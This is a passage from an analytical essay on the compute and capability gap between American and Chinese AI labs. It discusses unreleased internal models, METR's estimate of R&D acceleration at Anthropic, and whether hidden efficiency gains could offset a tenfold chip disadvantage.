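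Export controls and the huge American data centres now under construction could widen the gap further. But Chinese labs can smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud, and China may eventually make enough of its own. Epoch AI doesn't expect the gap to narrow much in the next two or three years.

### Models that labs keep to themselves

The index covers mostly models that people outside the labs can use. If American labs hold their best models back for longer than Chinese labs do, the measured lag is too short:

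true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

If the measured lag is eight months, the American delay is three months and the Chinese delay is one, the true lag is ten months. At a G of 12.6, the extra two months raise the lead in effective compute by about 1.5×.

Reports from November 2026 suggest that the American delay is real. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. The sources are anonymous, and many are worried about safety, but some of the evidence is public. For example, an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

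Anthropic's case is better documented because METR investigated it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models from METR's report, whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) compares METR's scores for two of these models with the scores of public models of the same date. The gaps were 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's version of the index, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace of 29 points a year.

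Three weeks is a small correction and doesn't seem to fit the description "far more powerful". But dprkay thinks the paired models are different versions of the same pre-trained model. If so, the comparison would miss any advance from a newer pre-training run. The most recent of the three, which scored very well, had no such counterpart.

The correction could grow if the labs keep future frontier models for internal use only, which Mills reports is under debate inside the labs and among AI researchers. Chinese labs would then seem to catch up with the best released American models while the real gap widened. They would also have weaker models to distil, so some of their apparent efficiency would disappear.

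### Could hidden gains outweigh the chips?

Epoch AI thinks the side with less compute probably can't make up a tenfold gap, since none of the three routes seems to offer it a tenfold gain. But it doesn't rule this out, especially if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

Reasoning models illustrate the effect a new method can have between labs whose computing power is less unequal. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 was 8 points ahead of Anthropic's best model on Epoch AI's index. By late November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was within half a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that each lab had a single, roughly twofold speed-up, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic about a year later. On this account, OpenAI's lead came from a better method and lasted only until Anthropic mastered it too.

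The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic points to larger gains. Zvi quotes METR's more precise estimate that benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), and its confidence that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, and Anthropic's effective compute was previously growing 12.6× a year, the frontier rate in the earlier example, it would now be growing about 120× a year. With training compute still growing 4.2× a year, methods and data would have to supply about 29× a year instead of 3×. After one year, a rival whose methods still improved at 3× would be about ten times less efficient, a gap as large as the one in chips. METR's range would put the yearly gain from methods and data anywhere from 11× to 290×, so the calculation mostly shows that a modest-looking acceleration could reflect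 a very large gain in efficiency.

Outsiders can't check which methods are responsible. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, called the details commercially sensitive and a possible "roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic evidently believes it knows things its rivals don't. But it was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and a reputation for valuable secrets would have helped the sale.

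OpenAI's recent jump in pre-training may owe more to compute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research it had accumulated to a large stock of unused compute. gw isn't certain of this explanation but thinks Cotra and Denain should have included it in their analysis. If it is right, some of OpenAI's efficiency gains went unused for up to two years, and any comparison of released models would have missed them.

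Most of this evidence for large hidden gains comes from companies that already have the most chips, so the gains would add to the American lead. To overcome a tenfold disadvantage in compute, a Chinese lab would need methods more than ten times as efficient as the best American ones, including those that American labs keep secret. If efficiency improves 3× a year, the Chinese lab's methods would have to be just over two years ahead.
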